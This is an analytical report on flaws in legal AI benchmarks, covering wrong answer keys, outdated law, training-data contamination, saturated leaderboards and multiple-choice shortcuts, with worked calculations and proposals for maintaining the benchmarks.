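| International law | 95 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Jurisprudence | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Professional law had the fourth-highest share of faulty questions among MMLU's 57 subjects, at 18% compared with an estimated 6.5% for MMLU as a whole. But only 2 of the 18 faulty questions had a wrong key, while 11 had more than one correct option. Some of those 11 may be faulty because they don't name a jurisdiction. The questions assume US law without saying so, and the law differs between American states.

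Later checks of legal benchmarks have mostly covered questions with written answers. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit that removed 11 of 200 legal questions (5.5%), about half for faults in the question and half for faults in the reference answer. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) reports "a substantial number" of flawed answers in LawBench, a Chinese benchmark whose legal consultation questions and answers came from online advice platforms. Some of the flawed answers reached the wrong legal conclusion or misread a statute.

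The audit in *VersionRAG* (2025) found fewer faults. Two annotators, working without seeing each other's labels, checked 120 reference answers about successive versions of software documents and UK legislation. Two answers, both about software, were wrong, and two more were only partly right, one of them about legislation. This audit is also the easiest to recheck, because the labels and the written instructions are public and the passage behind each label is recorded.

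Averaging these rates would not give a sound typical figure for legal benchmarks, because the keys came from different sources and the auditors defined faults differently. A language model wrote the LegalBench.PT keys, while the keys for other benchmarks were copied from exams or websites.

### What practising lawyers' answers revealed

Canaverde and colleagues also had 22 Portuguese lawyers answer LegalBench.PT items, mostly in batches of 50. The lawyers could consult legal texts, books and the internet, but not language models or other people. Their scores ranged from 56% to 91% and averaged about 72%. GPT-4o averaged about 85% on the same batches, and only four lawyers beat either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

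The team asked two of the lawyers, who had missed 32 of 100 items between them, why their answers differed from the key, and received comments on 13 items. In 7 cases, the key was right and the lawyer had overlooked something, which the lawyers blamed on answering so many questions in a row. In the other 6, both the key and the lawyer's answer were defensible.

Canaverde and colleagues estimate that about 15 of the 100 items are ambiguous, assuming the same proportion holds for all 32 misses. With only 13 comments, the plausible range is about 7 to 23. The estimate would also be too high if the lawyers were more likely to comment on items they wanted to dispute.

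None of the 13 items had a wrong key, which is surprising if the true rate of wrong keys is 12%. At that rate, the 100 items would include about 12 wrong keys, and careful lawyers would disagree with most of them. About 5 of the 13 comments should then have concerned a wrong key. Either the 13 items weren't typical, or the share of wrong keys is closer to the bottom of the 5–27% range.

Canaverde and colleagues think another result supports the higher rate. Two lawyers answered each of 350 items and agreed on 62.4% of them. Where they agreed, their answer differed from the key 11.1% of the time, close to the first lawyer's 12%.

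Two lawyers can make the same mistake, so this support is weaker than it looks. The lawyers in these pairs scored about 74% on average. If their mistakes were independent, they would choose the same wrong answer on about 2% of four-option items and 7% of true-or-false items. The observed rate was about 7% of all items (62.4% × 11.1%), so coincidence could explain from a third to all of these cases, depending on how many items were true-or-false.

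### Two strange examples in LexEval

The English paper on LexEval includes two examples that look wrong. Both belong to tasks that Li and colleagues converted from a large collection of Chinese criminal cases. *CAIL2018* (2018), the paper that introduced the collection, describes how a program extracted the applicable articles of law and prison terms from the judgments.

The printed key for the methamphetamine item is Article 490, which doesn't exist. The small amount sold doesn't rule out Article 347, the option on drug trafficking. That article applies "regardless of the quantity involved", according to China Daily's 2015 English text of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*.

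The Chinese item may well be correct, and a mistake in the English example seems more likely. The Chinese item's key should come from the case record and its distractors from other articles, so a non-existent article shouldn't appear as either. The program could have misread a number in a judgment, but CAIL2018 leaves out articles that appeared in fewer than 30 cases, which would remove most such errors.

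The other example is the stolen scooter item, which has "25–80 years" as one of its five answer options. All 1,000 items in the task have the same options. No fixed prison term in China could be that long, because the maximum is 15 years, or 25 for someone who commits several crimes, according to *Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2021).

LexEval's sentence bands make more sense in months. Researchers who predict prison sentences in China commonly count in months, and *FairLex* (2022), for example, uses bands such as up to 12, 36 or 60 months. If the LexEval bands were in years, most ordinary crimes would fall into the first band and the task would be easy, yet GPT-4 scored only 53.7%. But if they are in months, a ten-year sentence (120 months) falls between 80 months and life imprisonment, so Li and colleagues would have had to leave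 such cases out.

If the wrong unit appears only in the English paper, it affects no scores. If it also appears in the Chinese options, the key for a 30-month sentence would be "25–80 years", and a model that correctly predicted two and a half years would choose "0–10 years" and be marked wrong. GPT-4's low score is also consistent with an error in the Chinese options.

A reader could settle both cases by checking the key in one of the released Chinese items and the unit of time in the other. Without that check, the examples are evidence only that the English paper contains mistakes, which doesn't establish that LexEval's keys are wrong.

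A wrong article number affects one item, but a wrong unit could affect hundreds, because the same program or template produced them all. Such errors can occur even when no one has misunderstood the law. *JBE-QA* (2025), a dataset of Japanese bar exam questions, reports that a manual review found and corrected some answers that automatic extraction had attached to the wrong questions.

### How wrong keys change a score

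Let a be a model's true accuracy, e the share of items with a wrong key, and m the probability that a wrong answer matches a wrong key. Then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)me

The first part counts correct answers to items with correct keys. The second counts wrong answers that earn a mark because they match a wrong key. A correct answer earns nothing when the key is wrong. A four-option item has three wrong options, so m is 1/3 if the model picks among them at random.

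The table uses that value of m, with the 12% found in LegalBench.PT and the two ends of its confidence interval:

| True accuracy | Measured, 5% wrong keys | Measured, 12% wrong keys | Measured, 27% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 88.0% | 73.0% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| 85% | 81.0% | 75.4% | 63.4% |

If a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − e. *Jais 3* cites a 2024 estimate that wrong keys limit the achievable score on *ArabicMMLU*, a general-knowledge test in Arabic, to about 96%.

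Wrong keys also narrow the measured gap between models. With 12% of keys wrong, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.4, because the formula multiplies every gap by 1 − e − me, which is 0.84 here. If the two models' mistakes are otherwise independent, telling the models apart with the same confidence takes about a third more questions, even when both answer the same set.

A high score can put a rough limit on the share of wrong keys. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.1% on LegalBench.PT, so the share can't be much above 15%, and 27% would be impossible, unless Claude often chose the wrong answers that the key marks as correct.

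Items with two correct options lower scores less than items with a wrong key, because a model that picks at random between the two correct options still gets half the marks on average. In MMLU's professional law sample, 11 items with two correct options and 2 with wrong keys would limit an expert to an average of about 92.5%, leaving aside the 5 unclear questions.

### When rankings reverse

The formula can't reverse a ranking as long as every model has the same m. But a model may share the key-writer's mistakes, either because it learned from the same flawed sources or because it memorised the published answers. Imagine a benchmark with 12% wrong keys and two models, X and Y. Model Y often chooses the same wrong option as the key:

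| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the key is right | 95% | 90% |
| Right answers where the key is wrong | 95% | 40% |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 1.7% | 60% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 84% |
| Measured accuracy | 83.8% | 86.4% |

Model Y comes out ahead although it knows much less law.

Much smaller differences matter when models' scores are close. On LegalBench.PT, GPT-4o, which wrote the answer keys, leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.3 points. If 12% of the keys are wrong, GPT-4o could gain that lead by matching the wrong keys 2.5 percentage points more often than Claude (12% × 2.5% = 0.3%).

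*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which covers 114 models and seven benchmarks, reports a case outside law. One reward model, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models. The benchmark may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that benchmark.

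When Gema and colleagues counted only the sound professional law questions in MMLU, Qwen2 72B rose from tenth to second among ten leading models, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. Chance could explain much of this reshuffling, because only 82 questions remained. That gives each score a margin of error of about 10 points, and the ten scores ranged from 61% to 77%.

Models also did about as well on the faulty professional law questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the published answers. The scores are not strong evidence of this, because most of the faulty questions had several correct options rather than a wrong key, so a model could match the key just by knowing the law.

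*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a larger test, in medicine, of how removing faulty questions changes scores. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 125 multiple-choice questions as faulty. Removing them raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and broke a tie between two of them, but did not otherwise change their order. Doctors might disagree with some of the flags, since a language model made them. Still, the result suggests that faulty questions can lower every model's score without changing the ranking much.

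### Why it isn't enough to check what models miss

Some teams check only the keys that differ from models' answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, rechecked a question only if at most one model had matched its key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of one exam. This method would miss any wrong key that two or more models had matched.

This method can favour the models that decide which items get checked. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 60 of them with wrong keys, and models A and B are equally good. A matches 20 of the wrong keys, B matches a different 20, and each gives the legally correct answer to the other 40. Lawyers then check only the items that A missed:

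| Marks on the 60 items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any corrections | 20 | 20 |
| After lawyers check only A's misses | 60 | 20 |
| After lawyers check all 60 | 40 | 40 |

Model A gains 40 marks from the corrections and keeps 20 undeserved marks. Model B gains 20 marks but loses the 20 it got by matching wrong keys. The two equal models therefore end up 4 percentage points apart on the whole benchmark.

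Checking every item that at least one strong model misses, as in *Jais 3*, would catch all 60 errors in this example. But this method misses wrong keys that all the models match, so the 5.5% of legal questions removed in that audit is best read as a minimum error rate, provided the removals were justified.

The error rate from a selective check is also misleading if readers apply it to the whole benchmark. The medical audit in *From Small to Large* avoided this by including three groups of questions. The auditor flagged 60 of the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, and at least 59 of the 107 that every model missed. The published totals imply that it flagged no more than 6 of 60 random questions that every model answered correctly. Someone who saw only the results for the questions every model missed would think that more than half the benchmark was faulty.

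Even a low fault rate among unflagged items can add up to many faults. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. At those rates, a benchmark of 5,000 items with 200 flags would have 162 faulty items among the flagged and 144 among the rest. About 6% of all items would be faulty, and repairing only the flagged ones would leave almost half the faults in place.

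### Correcting a published benchmark

A correction is most useful when readers can tell which scores it affects. Gema and colleagues kept each original question and answer key in their dataset and added columns for the type of error, the source, the suggested answer and the likely cause of the error. They also keep older versions of the dataset, and anyone can propose a correction on its public page. A legal benchmark could do the same and add the governing statute or ruling to each entry.

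Rescoring models after a key changes takes almost no work if their answers are still available. Li and colleagues released the models' raw answers to LexEval, and a Stanford University site has since regraded the multiple-choice ones by comparing the chosen letters with the key. If the key to the methamphetamine item had to change from C to B, the site could repeat the comparison in seconds. But if the sentencing options needed a new unit, the models would have to answer again, because the question would be different.

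Benchmark makers can also publish a subset without the faulty items. This is quicker than repairing them, but it changes the mix of subjects and skills, so scores on the subset aren't directly comparable with old ones. Reporting scores on both the full set and the subset for a while would show how much of a change in score comes from removing items.

Some faulty items are worth keeping. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests changing the key to "not available" when a medical record lacks the information needed for a calculation, and telling models in the instructions that they may abstain. An early draft of the chair item didn't say whether the seller was a dealer, so it could similarly test whether a model notices the missing fact.

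It matters who makes the corrections. For *From Query to Counsel*, a language model flagged doubtful LawBench answers and suggested changes, and legal professionals then reviewed them line by line. The paper documents every change and the reason for it. But it also presents a new legal consultation system and uses the corrected answers to evaluate it. Scores for every system under both the old and new answers would show whether the corrections happened to favour the new system.

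When an answer key is corrected, the correction also has to be made in other datasets that reuse the questions. Gema and colleagues found that errors from MMLU persisted in MMLU-Pro, a harder test built partly from the same questions. Legal datasets also share items, with some from CAIL2018 reused in LexEval and some from LexEval later reused in LexAgentHallu. If each item kept its original identifier, anyone who corrected a key could find the copies and notify the teams that maintain them.

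## How long does a question stay usable?

A question's answer key can be right when a benchmark comes out and wrong two years later because the law has changed. A question can also stop being useful while its answer key is still right, either because models have learned the answer from the internet or because all the leading models get it right, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

### When the law changes

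A legislature can amend or repeal a provision, and a court can overrule an earlier decision, which then no longer binds later courts. Transitional rules determine which version of the law governs earlier events and cases already under way. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the version that applies is usually the one in force when the relevant events happened, but there are exceptions.

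China's 2021 Civil Code reversed the answer to some inheritance questions. Here is an invented example:

> Wang died without a will. He had no spouse or children, and his parents and grandparents were already dead. His brother is alive. His sister died before him and left a daughter. Who inherits?

Under Article 11 of the old Succession Law, only the descendants of a dead child could inherit in the child's place, so the key would be "the brother alone". Article 1128 of the Civil Code extends this right to the children of a dead brother or sister, so the key is now "the brother and the niece", normally in equal shares. Inheritance opens at death under both laws, according to Global Law Office's *《民法典》继承编的主要变化与适用简析*. The old key would still be right if the stem said that Wang died in 2019.

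The Code also changed the law on conflicting wills. A notarised will used to prevail over a later will in another form, but now the latest will prevails, as a lawyer explained in Xinmin Weekly (2024).

LexEval may contain outdated answer keys. Li and colleagues took its 500 items on legal concepts, some of which cover civil law, from JEC-QA, a question collection published in 2020. The items in both datasets are undated, so an outsider can't easily tell which ones need rechecking.

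A change can also leave an item with no correct answer. In a practice question from PastPaperHero's *NCBE MBE Presentation of Evidence Inconsistent Statements and Conduct*, a witness testifies that she saw the defendant at home on the night of the crime, although she had told the police she hadn't. The reader must decide what the earlier statement can be used for.

Under the old federal rule, the answer was "Only to impeach the witness's credibility". The statement could be used to prove the facts only if the witness had made it under oath at a formal proceeding (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The US Supreme Court (2026) ordered that requirement removed, effective 1 December 2026. The closest option is now "As substantive evidence in all cases", but that is too broad because judges can still exclude such statements on other grounds.

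The order also covers pending cases "insofar as just and practicable", so a question about a January 2027 trial in a case that began in 2026 may have no certain answer.

### How many items go out of date?

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law in force in September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since been amended or repealed. Some of these decisions date from 1935, so a new benchmark should go out of date much more slowly. The team's earlier benchmark, NitiBench, used the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of the citations in its main part were outdated.

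Many amendments don't affect the answer. One changed "the man and the woman" to "each spouse" in Thailand's rule on dividing marital property, but each person still gets half. NitiBench+ has 759 items that cite amended law. The amendment changed the rule in 428 of them and only the wording in the other 331. When models read the current text instead of the text in force at the time of the decision, their scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10 on the items where the rule had changed and didn't fall on the rest.

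### Dating, checking or retiring an item

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the date in the stem | The key and old scores stay valid | The item gradually becomes a test of past law |
| Attach an expiry check to the gold authority | The item keeps testing current law | Lawyers must review flagged items, and new keys make old scores less comparable |
| Retire the item | No doubtful key remains | Fields where the law changes often lose the most items |

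Stating the date takes the least work, but it has to be the date that determines which law applies. In the inheritance item, this is the date of Wang's death. For an item based on a court ruling, the stem should also give the date the court in the question decides the case, because courts often apply a new ruling to earlier events.

An expiry check needs the authority record to include a start and end date for each provision. For *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), law students recorded such dates for 13 amendment versions of Chinese criminal and procedural laws from 2000 to 2025. A program can then flag every item whose provision has expired, and a lawyer can decide whether the correct answer has changed. At the Thai rates, after two years the program would flag about 23 items in a benchmark of 1,000 items with one citation each, and the rule would have changed for about 13 of them.

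The program should use official consolidated texts, not statutes updated by a language model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models applied amendments to statutes. Their output matched the correct text exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Even with official texts, the check will miss overruled decisions and new laws that affect an item without amending the provision it cites.

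Retiring items can shrink a benchmark quickly. To keep its tax part current, NitiBench used only rulings since 2021 that matched the latest tax code, which left 50 questions.

The best default is probably to date every item and attach an expiry check to those meant to test current law. Items like the one on the witness, which no longer have a correct option, are better retired. Most benchmark makers would first need better records. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in at least some reference answers, but only 10 date every item and 9 record the version of the statute.

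### Knowing past law and applying the right law

Experts wrote the 300 items in LexEval's "legal evolution" task, including the one on the age of criminal responsibility, from the revision records of Chinese laws. These items test legal history. A model could handle today's cases well without knowing that history. It could also know the history and still apply the wrong version of a law to a case.

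The 2024 results are a poor measure of either ability. GPT-4 scored 14.0% without examples and only 16.4% with three worked examples in the prompt. Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B, which ranked twelfth overall, scored 19.7% without examples. Because a much weaker model did better than GPT-4 and both scored this low, guessing and the answer format may have mattered more than knowledge of legal history.

Huang and colleagues tested language models separately on current and earlier Chinese civil law. They collected 51,956 civil judgments, half decided under the Civil Code and half under earlier laws. They gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked them to name the applicable provisions in the right version. All nine scored above 70% on Civil Code cases and below 25% on cases under earlier laws. Depending on the model, 69–94% of the errors came from citing the Civil Code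 where an earlier law applied.

The models could distinguish between the versions. In a separate two-option test, they correctly classified 88–100% of provisions as belonging to the Civil Code or an earlier law. A short reminder to consider when events occurred and whether the new law applies to them raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6's score only from about 2% to about 11%. Newer models may do better.

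Models can also make the opposite mistake and apply a rule that has been replaced. For *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), Prior, Schultz and Grabmair wrote 312 questions on German statutes that distinguish the two errors. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), three AI systems scored 50–70% on ten cases about a 2018 amendment to Indian contract law, compared with 80–100% on settled contract doctrine. Ten cases are weak evidence, but they show why an outdated answer key is a problem, since it gives a model credit for applying the replaced rule.

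Benchmark makers can test for both errors with pairs of items. One version of the inheritance item could have Wang die in 2019 and the other in 2022. A model that always applies the Civil Code would get only the 2022 version right, and one that always applies the old law would get only the 2019 version right. Both models would score zero if a pair counted as correct only when both answers were right. *LexKairos* (2026) includes questions about when a law took effect, which can serve as a separate test of legal history.

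### Has the model seen the answer?

Past exam questions are especially exposed to contamination because exam candidates want copies with solutions. One test-preparation site hosts *2017 年国家司法考试真题及答案解析（卷一）* (2021), a paper from China's 2017 judicial exam with answers and explanations. Publishing a benchmark also exposes newly written items. Li and colleagues, for example, put LexEval online, including the items their experts wrote.

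Models can also learn outdated law from published solutions. An answer page for an evidence course at Indiana University relies on the oath requirement that the Supreme Court has now removed from the federal rule.

There are four common ways to test for memorisation:

- Search the model's training data for the text of the item. This is the most direct test, but outsiders rarely have access to the data.
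- Remove an option and ask the model to reproduce it word for word.
- Change a fact so that the right answer changes, and see whether the model still gives the old answer.
- Compare scores on items published before and after the model's training data ends.

Asking a model to supply missing text can be a misleading test of whether it has seen a legal question before. A model that reproduces option A in the Article 645 item may have learned the article from the civil code. Changing a fact works better for the chair item. A model that chooses D either knows the three-month limit or has seen the answer key. If the dealer withdraws the offer on 1 July instead of 1 May, a model that knows the limit should change its answer. Comparing scores on older and newer items is less conclusive because the newer ones may be harder.

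Yu and colleagues compared the documents in their MSLR dataset with the legal texts used to train Lawyer LLaMA, a Chinese legal model. They used ROUGE, which scores word overlap between texts from 0 to 1. Every score was below 0.03, so they concluded that the training texts did not include MSLR and called the dataset "contamination-free."

This is weak evidence because it concerns one model's training data, while Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-4, DeepSeek and others. Other developers could have collected MSLR's source documents, which are official decisions from 2005 to 2024.

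A low ROUGE score may not rule out an exact copy. Yu and colleagues used the F1 version, which falls when one text is much longer than the other. If a document appears word for word in a collection 100 times as long, recall is 1 and precision is about 0.01, so F1 is about 0.02, below the reported 0.03. Yu and colleagues don't explain how they divided the training texts, so it is unclear whether this affected their result. The highest overlap between each MSLR document and any single training document would be more informative. The step-by-step annotations were new, though, so a model that had seen a decision would not necessarily have seen its reference analysis.

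### What private questions cost

Keeping items private gives better protection. Akarajaradwong and colleagues published 498 of the 1,670 NitiBench+ items, kept 500 secret for the leaderboard and held 672 in reserve. The published files contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can use to filter the files out of training data, but it works only if they choose to do so.

Keeping the questions and answer keys secret prevents outsiders from checking the keys or rerunning the test. Letting independent lawyers inspect the secret items under a confidentiality agreement would help with checking the keys. The underlying court decisions may also be public, so a model could know an outcome without having seen the question.

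New questions have no past exposure, but good ones take time to produce. NCBE typically spends about three years drafting, revising and finalising a bar exam question, including a trial on a live exam. The law can change during that time, so reviewers should repeat the source check just before release.

### When the leading models score the same

LegalBench, the American-led collection of legal tasks, is close to saturation for the best models. The leaderboard in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) had these scores on 1 October 2026:

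| Rank | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 88.56% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% |
| 16 | GPT-5 | 86.02% |
| 33 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 version) | 84.32% |

The top three models scored within 0.26 points of each other. Only 4.2 points separate the first model from the thirty-third, despite eighteen months of progress between them. Grok 4.7 scored 84.39%, lower than Grok 4.6 (86.31%) and Grok 4.5 (85.97%).

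The gaps between the top scores are so small that they may come from the choice of questions. Suppose two models answer the same n items, and exactly one model is right on 6% of them. The 95% margin of error on the gap between their scores is about 1.96 × √(0.06/n), or about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 items. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.26 points would take about 34,000 items, and a gap of 0.05 points would take over 900,000.

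Wrong answer keys can also create a gap this small if one model matches them slightly more often than the other. Adding more questions with the same error rate wouldn't remove this advantage.

Wrong answer keys might also explain why scores have stopped rising much above 88%. Lawyers could check this by reviewing the items that all the top models miss. If most of those items turned out to be faulty, the top models would already be close to the highest score that the keys allow; otherwise, LegalBench could still measure progress.

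A saturated benchmark can no longer show which model is best, but it is still useful for comparing weaker or cheaper models and for noticing when an update makes a model worse.

### A maintenance schedule

Nobody has established the best intervals for rechecking a legal benchmark. This would be a reasonable starting point:

| What to check | When | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments and repeals of cited provisions | Monthly, and on the date a known change takes effect | A program flags items, and a lawyer in the field reviews them |
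| Later rulings on cited cases | Every six months | A specialist in the field |
| Challenges from users | As they arrive | A lawyer who neither wrote nor reviewed the item |
| A random sample of unflagged items | Yearly | Lawyers from outside the project |
| Signs of memorisation | When a major new model joins the leaderboard | The technical team |
| Gaps between the leading models | At each leaderboard update | The technical team, which requests harder items if the gaps are within the margin of error |

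Maintainers should post urgent corrections in a public list at once, but they should collect changes to the test itself into numbered versions, perhaps once a year. Anyone reporting a score should include the version number. Otherwise, a model could seem to improve because the maintainers had removed hard items.

Bar examiners use a statistical adjustment called equating to account for differences in difficulty between versions of the exam. When they added civil procedure to the old bar exam in 2015, they calculated scores with and without the new questions. Near the passing scores, the two results differed by at most 0.2 points on a 200-point scale, and no candidate's pass or fail result changed, according to The Bar Examiner's *Bar Exam Q&A*.

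Benchmark makers can measure how difficulty changes between an old version and a new one by running the same models on both. If five models average 88% on the old version and 84% on the new one, the new version is about 4 points harder for those models. The difference may vary by model, so rerunning each model is safer than subtracting 4 points from its old score.

Developers eventually withdraw old models, after which no one can run them on a new version of a benchmark. Benchmark makers can still compare them with newer models if every version includes the same set of questions, called anchor items. Suppose a withdrawn model scored 86% on the old version and a current one scores 84% on the new version. If they scored 85% and 89%, respectively, on the same 1,000 anchor items, the current model is probably better, since the margin of error on that gap is about 3 points. The anchor items should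 stay private because they are in use the longest and so have the most time to leak into training data.

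## Does choosing the right option show legal ability?

A model may pick D in the chair item by applying the rule that a dealer's promise to hold an offer open binds for three months at most. It may instead eliminate the other options using less legal knowledge, or use a clue in their wording. Careful review makes these shortcuts less likely but can't fully prevent them, because any list of options gives some help.

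### Shortcuts and how to test for them

| Shortcut | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one position | Ask each question several times with the options in a different order | The model keeps its letter although the option behind it has changed |
| Choosing by length | Run a simple program that always picks the longest option | The program beats the chance rate |
| Answering from the options alone | Hide the stem | The model scores well above chance |
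| Elimination | Add options, or remove them all and ask for an open answer | Accuracy falls by more than the lower chance rate explains |

Elimination is the hardest of these to judge because it is partly a legal skill. Suppose a model can apply the rule that a dealer's signed offer can bind without payment, but not the three-month limit. It can reject option A and pick one of the other three at random, with a one in three chance of earning the mark without being able to apply the limit.

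Test designers usually guard against position effects by spreading the correct answers evenly over the letters, as Fan and colleagues did in LEXam. A model that always answers C then scores 25%, the same as a random guesser. This protects the average score but doesn't show whether position influences individual answers. To find out, a tester can ask each question four times, put the correct answer in a different position each time, and give a mark only if all four responses are right. Always answering C would then earn nothing, and random guessing would succeed on about 0.4% of questions. Studies from 2023 and 2024, cited by Fan and colleagues, found that models could change their answers unpredictably when the order or phrasing of the options changed. Current models may be steadier.

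The length test can be run without a language model. Always picking the longest option should score about 25% on a well-edited benchmark with four options per question. In the chair item, the longest option is B, which is wrong.

Hiding the question stem can reveal items that people can guess from the options alone. For example, someone who saw only the four options in LexEval's privacy question could guess that the answer is the doctor who discloses patients' conditions without authorisation.

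A high score from the options alone isn't always a bad sign in law, though. Option B in the chair item misstates the code whatever the facts are, so a model that knows the code can reject it without reading the stem. People with no legal training can exploit wording but not knowledge of the code, so their scores are a useful comparison. If they got 40% of four-option items right from the options alone, the wording would reveal the answer in roughly a fifth of the items, after correcting for guessing ((0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75). Even that would show only that a shortcut exists, because a model might still work from the facts when it can see them.

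### LEXam with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options

LEXam, the benchmark of Zurich law exams, provides recent evidence on answering legal questions by elimination. Each option is a combination of legal statements, such as "statements 1 and 3", and Fan and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from all the incorrect combinations.

For a separate experiment they took 385 questions with five statements each and changed only the number of options. Seven models answered every version:

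| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| o3-mini | 50.0% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% |
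| Random guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

Blind guessing explains only part of the fall in Gemini's score. If Gemini had known some answers and guessed blindly on the rest, its score corrected for chance would be the same regardless of the number of options. The corrected score is 58% with four options and 34% with 32.

Partial knowledge explains much more. Five statements that can each be true or false have 32 possible combinations. Suppose a model is sure about three of the statements and knows nothing about the other two. Four combinations then fit what it knows, only one of which is right. If all 32 combinations are listed as options, the model has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. With the same knowledge, its chance rises to about 47% with 16 options, 70% with 8 and 86% with 4, because shorter lists leave out more of the wrong combinations that it can't rule out.

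Fan and colleagues attribute the models' sensitivity partly to guessing and "spurious signals", and warn that standard multiple-choice tests may give overly optimistic results. The warning seems right, but the fall isn't evidence of spurious signals. These options contain hardly any, because each statement, true or false, appears in about half of the wrong combinations. A model that just knew some of the law and used it sensibly could show the whole pattern. LEXam even prompts models to explain why each wrong option fails.

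A model can also know a fair amount and still score low on questions with 32 options, because misjudging one statement makes the whole answer wrong. If Gemini's judgments were independent and equally accurate, its score of 35.6% would mean that it judged about 81% of individual statements correctly.

The number of options affects rankings too. DeepSeek-V3 was third of the seven models with four options and last with 32. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 with four options was well within the margin of error, but with 32 it trailed by nine points, which is probably outside the margin. A benchmark maker who wants to reward complete knowledge of a topic should therefore offer many combinations, while four options are enough to show that a model knows something about it.

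In LEXam's larger set with 16 options, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%. All the models did worse when the question asked which statements were incorrect, and small models then scored at about chance. Accuracy also fell a little when "None of the statements" was among the options. A lawyer who knows the rules would lose few marks because of negative wording, so some of the drop on those questions may have nothing to do with law. However, the negatively worded questions were different questions and may have been harder.

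Language also seems to matter. In the experiment with 385 questions, Gemini scored 75.2% in English and 64.9% in German when each question had four options. With 32 options, its scores fell to 49.6% in English and 27.6% in German. The English and German questions come from different exams, so they may also differ in legal difficulty.

### Accuracy and graded points are different scales

Fan and colleagues also tested models on 2,541 of LEXam's open questions and held back the other 300 as examples for prompts. Here are the results for some of the models that took both kinds of test:

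| Model | Open questions, points out of 100 | Four options, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 62.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8 | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.6 | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3 | 28.2% |
| Phi-4 | 38.5 | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 24.0% |

The scores in the table don't show whether open questions are harder for models than multiple-choice ones. Fan and colleagues write that models struggle particularly with open questions, but GPT-5 scores higher on those than on multiple choice. The two formats are scored differently. An open answer that covers half of the professor's points gets about half marks, while a multiple-choice answer that is right on four statements out of five gets nothing. Guessing earns 25% on multiple choice and close to nothing on open questions, which is why Llama 3.1 8B appears to do better at multiple choice. The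 two formats also use different questions, and a stricter grader could lower every number in the first column without any change in the models.

To find out which format is harder, a tester would have to ask the same questions with and without answer options. For the chair item, the tester would show a model only the stem, and a lawyer would check whether the model concludes that the dealer is bound, and for the right reason. If a model scored 80% with options and 60% without them under the same standard, the options would have raised its score by 20 percentage points.

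Comparing the order of the models is safer than comparing their scores. Across fourteen of the models that took both tests, the scores have a correlation of about 0.89. That is strong, but a high correlation is easier to get when the models range from very small ones to GPT-5.

Llama 3.3 70B's result is an exception worth checking. The model scored barely above chance with four options but 26.1% with sixteen, about four times chance. Adding options shouldn't make a model look more knowledgeable. Perhaps the scoring program couldn't parse many of its four-option answers. If so, its ranking below Phi-4 with four options is little evidence that it is the weaker model.

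### How lawyers checked the automated grading

Fan and colleagues used language models to mark the written answers because lawyers could not have marked thousands of them for each of 35 models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each compared an answer with the professor's solution, and the lowest of the three marks counted. Taking the lowest mark limits the error if one grader marks its own answers, or those of a related model, too highly.

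Three legal experts on the team then independently marked 50 randomly chosen answers on a scale from 0 to 10. All three had a Swiss master's degree in law and had completed or were working on a doctorate. The marking took each of them about ten hours. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.70, and two experts typically differed by about two points on the same answer.

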